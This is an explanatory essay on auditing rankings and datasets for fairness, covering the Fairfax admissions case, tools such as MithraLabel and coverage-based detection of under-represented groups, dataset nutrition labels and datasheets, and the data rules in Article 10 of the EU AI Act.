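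*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* concerned neutral admissions criteria at a selective public high school in Virginia. In 2020 the board dropped the entrance exam, reserved places for top students from every public middle school and gave credit for factors such as low family income. The assessors did not know the applicants' race. Asian American students' share of the offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. It found no intent to discriminate. It also found no disparate impact, because Asian American students still made up a larger share of offers than of applications. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting, and so set no national rule.

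This decision helps a designer who wants to use neutral criteria, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the Fairfax board had ruled out any specific racial target and a fairness oracle usually contains one, such as a maximum of 60% African Americans.

Federal policy has also weakened one reason for changing the weights. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under the 1991 act, which the order did not change. An employer might therefore face less government pressure to correct a disparity, but no less risk of being sued by people who lose places because of the correction.

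### Who names the groups

A fairness oracle can check only the groups that someone has specified. For example, a list may meet separate targets for women and for Black applicants but still include hardly any Black women. In *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023), Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish therefore search for under-represented groups without a predefined list.

They give the example of a model that assigned grades when the COVID-19 pandemic cancelled school exams. The model relied partly on each school's past results and predicted that students from low-income families would fail Spanish even when they were native speakers. Few auditors would have thought to treat a school as a protected group. A check on Hispanic students as a whole might also have missed the problem, because the affected students were a small fraction of that group.

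In this method, a group is any combination of recorded values, such as "female and rural". The user sets a minimum group size, a range of list lengths and the lowest acceptable representation. The software starts with groups defined by one attribute, then adds more attributes step by step. When a group falls short, the software reports it and leaves out its subgroups to keep the results brief. It can reuse most of its work from one list length to the next, because the top 11 differs from the top 10 by one item. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, but in the tests the software nearly always reported fewer than 100.

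One test ranked 395 Portuguese students by their final mathematics grade. The user's rule required each group to have at least 80% of its proportional share of the top ten places. The software flagged women, who were 47% of the students but only three of the top ten, and rural students, who were 22% of the students but only one of the top ten. Neither finding is strong, because a random draw of ten students would include three women or fewer about 22% of the time, and one rural student or none about 31% of the time. The method doesn't test for chance, and searching through many groups will produce more chance results like these, so its results are better used as leads for an auditor than as proof of bias.

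To follow up these leads, Li and colleagues train a second model to imitate the ranking. They then use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate which attributes most affected a group's position. In the student data, the method correctly identified the final grade, the only attribute used in the ranking. A designer could use these estimates to decide which weight to reconsider.

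The user still has to choose sensible limits. Another setting in the student test required each group to fill all of the top ten places, and the software flagged both women and men.

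## MithraLabel: a label that shows whether a dataset suits a task

Ranking Facts describes a finished ranking, but many problems begin earlier, in the data. *MithraLabel* (Sun, Asudeh and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies the nutritional label to the dataset itself. The web tool covers four kinds of task: ranking, classification, prediction and clustering (grouping similar items). The user picks a dataset and a task, and the tool builds a label to help her decide whether the data suit the task.

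A column may suit one task and not another. In data on defendants, the number of prior arrests correlates strongly with reoffending, so it looks useful for predicting who will reoffend. But African Americans have many more prior arrests than other groups, which Sun and colleagues attribute to policing practices and segregation in poor neighbourhoods. A predictive model that uses this column will reflect that difference, though a researcher studying policing might want the column for that reason. A label could show the column's correlation with reoffending beside its correlation with race.

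### The eleven widgets

Sun and colleagues want a label to show whether a dataset includes enough people from minorities, whether it is biased, and whether it is correct. Two of the eleven widgets each address two of these questions.

| Property | Widgets |
|---|---|
| Coverage of minorities | Maximal uncovered patterns, diversity |
| Bias | Correlation, functional dependencies, association rules, value distributions, demographic parity, diversity |
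| Correctness | General information, value distributions, summary sketch, missing values, outliers |

A functional dependency exists when one column determines the value of another. For example, if everyone in the data who shares a postcode also shares a race, a model can infer race from the postcode. Association rules are looser links, such as "most people with this value also have that one". The demographic parity widget identifies the attributes whose top values are most and least evenly spread across the protected groups. The summary sketch is a small table of typical records.

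The correctness widgets can find blanks and odd values, but not a wrong value that looks plausible. The missing-values widget, for example, won't detect blanks that an analyst has already filled in.

The paper's sample label uses the COMPAS data. The user chooses ranking as the task, names race and sex as protected attributes, keeps a few columns such as the violence score, and restricts the label to people aged 20 to 70. She then picks three widgets by hand, so the sample doesn't show how well the tool chooses them. The general information widget gives the dataset's size and attribute types, the functional dependencies widget shows whether other columns reveal race or sex, and the maximal uncovered patterns widget shows which groups have too few records.

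### How the tool chooses widgets

Sun and colleagues argue that a label with every widget would overwhelm its readers. They define the widget selection problem as finding the set of widgets that gives the most information, or "profit", within a limited space. A set's profit isn't the sum of its widgets' profits, because their information overlaps. For example, a reader who already knows that postcode determines race learns little more from the correlation between them.

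The paper states two theorems about this problem. The first is that it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The second is that no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best label's profit, such as a half or a tenth, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt.

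Eleven widgets, however, form only 2,048 possible sets, which a computer could try almost instantly. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how much each widget, let alone each combination, is worth for a given task. The demonstration assumes that all widgets take up the same space and that their profits are independent. It then shows the *k* widgets with the highest profits. The user sets *k*, and the system learns the profits from what users choose.

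The tool keeps a table with a row for each widget and a column for each task. Every label that a user builds or adjusts adds one point, which the tool divides equally among the label's widgets. Suppose the column for the ranking task starts at zero and the first user picks correlation, outliers, missing values and value distributions. Each gains 1/4. A second user picks correlation and maximal uncovered patterns, so each gains 1/2. Correlation now has 3/4, maximal uncovered patterns 1/2 and the other three 1/4 each. The next user who asks for an automatic label with two widgets gets correlation and maximal uncovered patterns.

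This rule measures popularity. Sun and colleagues defend it by arguing that most data scientists can be expected to behave rationally, and so will choose the more informative widgets more often. But they also observe, at the start of the paper, that people in the field rarely run the statistical tests that would show whether a dataset suits a task. If so, data scientists' habits are a poor guide to what a label should include. Even a rational user may care mainly about a model's overall accuracy, and so have little reason to pick a widget about small minorities.

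The first users, graduate students in the group's own lab, also have a lasting influence because they supplied the starting values. Adjusted labels count too, so if a later user replaces only one of four suggested widgets, the other three apparently gain 1/4 each, whether or not she looked at them. The four-page paper has no test of whether the learned labels are better than a fixed list.

A user can also remove a widget she doesn't like. This does little harm when a data scientist makes a label for her own use, as in the paper. But a dataset's owner could remove the widget on uncovered groups before passing the label to a buyer. If many owners did this, the tool would suggest that widget less often to everyone else.

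Sun and colleagues left the proofs of both theorems, and further work on the selection problem, to a longer paper. *Chenkai Sun*, an online bibliography of the first author's work up to 2025, lists no such paper, but it includes MithraCoverage, a related 2020 demonstration about bias affecting groups defined by several attributes.

### Finding groups with too few records

The widget on uncovered groups has a firmer basis in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018). The paper defines a pattern as a combination of attribute values, such as "female and married", and its coverage as the number of records that match. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold set by the user. The paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30 records. An uncovered pattern is maximal if dropping any one of its conditions would give a pattern that meets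 the threshold.

This invented dataset has 116 people, and the threshold is 10.

| | Single | Married | Widowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 25 | 2 | 87 |
| Women | 20 | 6 | 3 | 29 |
| Total | 80 | 31 | 5 | 116 |

Four patterns are uncovered: widowed people, widowed men, widowed women and married women. The software reports only the maximal ones, widowed people and married women. It leaves out widowed men and widowed women because a shortage of widowed people implies a shortage of both. The shortage of married women is easier to overlook, because an analyst who checks each attribute separately will find enough women and enough married people.

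A dataset can match the population perfectly and still have this problem. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Asudeh and Jagadish co-wrote, gives the example of medical data on adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a perfect sample would give a model few pregnant people to learn from. The survey also describes the representation rate, which compares the sizes of groups. If every number in the table were ten times as large, every pattern would be covered, but there would still be only one woman for every three men.

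Asudeh and colleagues checked four attributes in the COMPAS data (sex, age group, race and marital status) with a threshold of 10 people. Each value met the threshold on its own, but 65 of the 600 possible patterns were maximal uncovered patterns, and 19 of those combined only two values. One of the 19 was widowed Hispanics. The data contained two, both of whom had offended several times, so a model could wrongly learn to treat other widowed Hispanics as likely to reoffend.

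They then tested whether missing groups make a model less accurate. They trained a decision tree, which makes a series of simple splits in the data, on the same four attributes. Its overall accuracy was 76%, but with no Hispanic women in the training data, it was right about fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in the test set. Its accuracy for them rose as the team added 20, 40, 60 and then 80 other Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

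The direction of this result is plausible, but a test on 20 people is too small to support a precise threshold, since each person accounts for five percentage points. The model also predicted a label the team had made from the number of prior offences, which is not the same as predicting future crime. In a similar test, when the training data included nobody from the group being tested, accuracy was 59% for men of "other races" and 39% for women of "other races". The number of records needed for a group therefore depends partly on how much the group resembles the rest of the data.

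The list of patterns can also become too long for a label. A construction in the paper produces a table with only 20 records and 20 yes-or-no attributes that has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. An expert has to remove combinations that hardly exist, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. The software can then suggest a small set of extra records to collect, which helps someone running a survey but not someone who has downloaded a finished dataset.

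### Estimating the size of any group

*Patterns Count-Based Labels for Datasets* (Moskovitch and Jagadish, 2020) proposes a short label that lets a reader estimate how many records match any pattern, meaning a combination of attribute values. The label stores the count of each value of every attribute and of each combination of values for a few chosen attributes. To estimate another count, the reader multiplies the count of the stored combination that fits the pattern by the share of records with each of the pattern's remaining values.

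The paper works through 18 records from a simplified version of the COMPAS data. Suppose the label stores combinations of age group and marital status, and a reader wants the number of married women aged 20 to 39. The label shows six married people of that age, and half of all the records are of women, so the estimate is

6 × 9/18 = 3,

which is correct. If the label instead stores combinations of sex and age group, it shows six women aged 20 to 39. A third of all the records are of married people, so the estimate is

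6 × 6/18 = 2.

The second estimate is too low because age and marital status are related in these data, where everyone under 20 is single. The label should store the combinations that would otherwise cause the largest errors. Finding the best set of attributes is computationally hard, so the software uses a shortcut that skips most of the possible sets.

On a COMPAS file with 60,843 rows and 17 attributes, the largest error was 494 rows when the label stored 9 combinations and 378 when it stored 87. These errors are only 0.8% and 0.6% of the file, but they can be large relative to a small group, and the file has only 390 rows for widowed people of any race. The largest relative errors were factors of 234 with the smaller label and 101 with the larger one, though the averages were 3.4 and 2.4. An estimator in PostgreSQL, a standard database program, did nearly as well as the smaller label,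 with a largest error of 532 rows and an average factor of 3.9.

The best large label for COMPAS also stored no combinations involving race or sex. It combined six administrative columns, including a supervision level and the text description of that level. Storing these columns together reduces the error because they are closely related, but it shows nothing about under-represented groups. Moskovitch and Jagadish motivate their method by noting that the data contain fewer Hispanic women than the separate totals for women and Hispanics would suggest. A reader of this label would have to estimate the number of Hispanic women by multiplying the two groups' shares of the data, which gives 1,915 rows instead of the true 1,731. However, the method lets a user minimize the error for sensitive attributes only, which would suit a fairness label better.

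In *COUNTATA*, Moskovitch and Jagadish (2020) turned the idea into an interactive tool. A user enters a pattern and gets an estimated count, with a range based on the average error. She can also set a threshold and get a list of groups that seem too small or too large. The average error can be misleading for rare groups, because a group of two can look like a group of fifty. Anyone who has the full data should check the exact count before relying on an estimate.

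### What people have to write themselves

Software can count the widows in a dataset, but it can't determine whether they agreed to be included. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, documents in which a dataset's creators answer questions like this. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists other questions, including who created the data, on whose behalf, and what it shouldn't be used for. A datasheet can also explain changes that aren't visible in the finished table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording why an analyst filled in missing values with the most common answer, and what those cells now mean.

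Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed a mixture of the two approaches in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018). Software can generate some of the label's modules, such as plots of pairs of attributes, while others need human input. Sun and colleagues nevertheless call the label "manually constructed".

The group behind it, the Data Nutrition Project, later asked data scientists and other practitioners what they needed. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, report that one fixed label couldn't serve everyone, because people usually assess a dataset with a particular use in mind. MithraLabel rests on the same idea, but the project applied it differently. In the second version of its label, the user selects an intended use and sees warnings about known problems relevant to that use, colour-coded to show whether a remedy exists. This version relied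 mostly on written information instead of statistics, although the team planned to bring statistics back.

Warnings written in advance don't depend on what earlier users clicked. But they take work to write, and they can miss a use that nobody expected. The project's staff also needed access to a dataset to label it, which is a problem when the data is private. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that someone might use a future version to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults.

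The label has since reached its third generation, with uses in healthcare and humanitarian work, according to Consumer Reports' undated page *Data Nutrition Project*. The page describes plans to release this version and a label-making tool in early 2023, followed by a library of labels and research with users.

Dataset documentation is generally still patchy. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. Instructions for using the data were the most common information, while most documents said very little about who would maintain the data or how they came about. The lack of information about origin matters because software is least able to reconstruct it. The study did not measure whether the documents helped anyone choose better data. *From Machine Learning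 Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites other research that found that such documents are inconsistent and incomplete, and that organizations have little incentive to write them.

### The EU's rules for training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will give some developers a legal incentive to check whether their data suit a task. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and university admissions. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they prepared them, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data.

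These duties closely match MithraLabel's three properties. A search for uncovered patterns could help a developer find gaps, but Article 10 sets no minimum number of records for a group, so the developer would still have to justify a threshold. The Act also requires technical documentation and mentions datasheets describing the training data as part of it. Developers must keep this documentation available for regulators but don't have to publish it.

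The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and admissions, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

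Article 10 may not apply to the simplest rankings. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only follows rules set by people, which probably describes an admissions formula whose weights an officer chose by hand.
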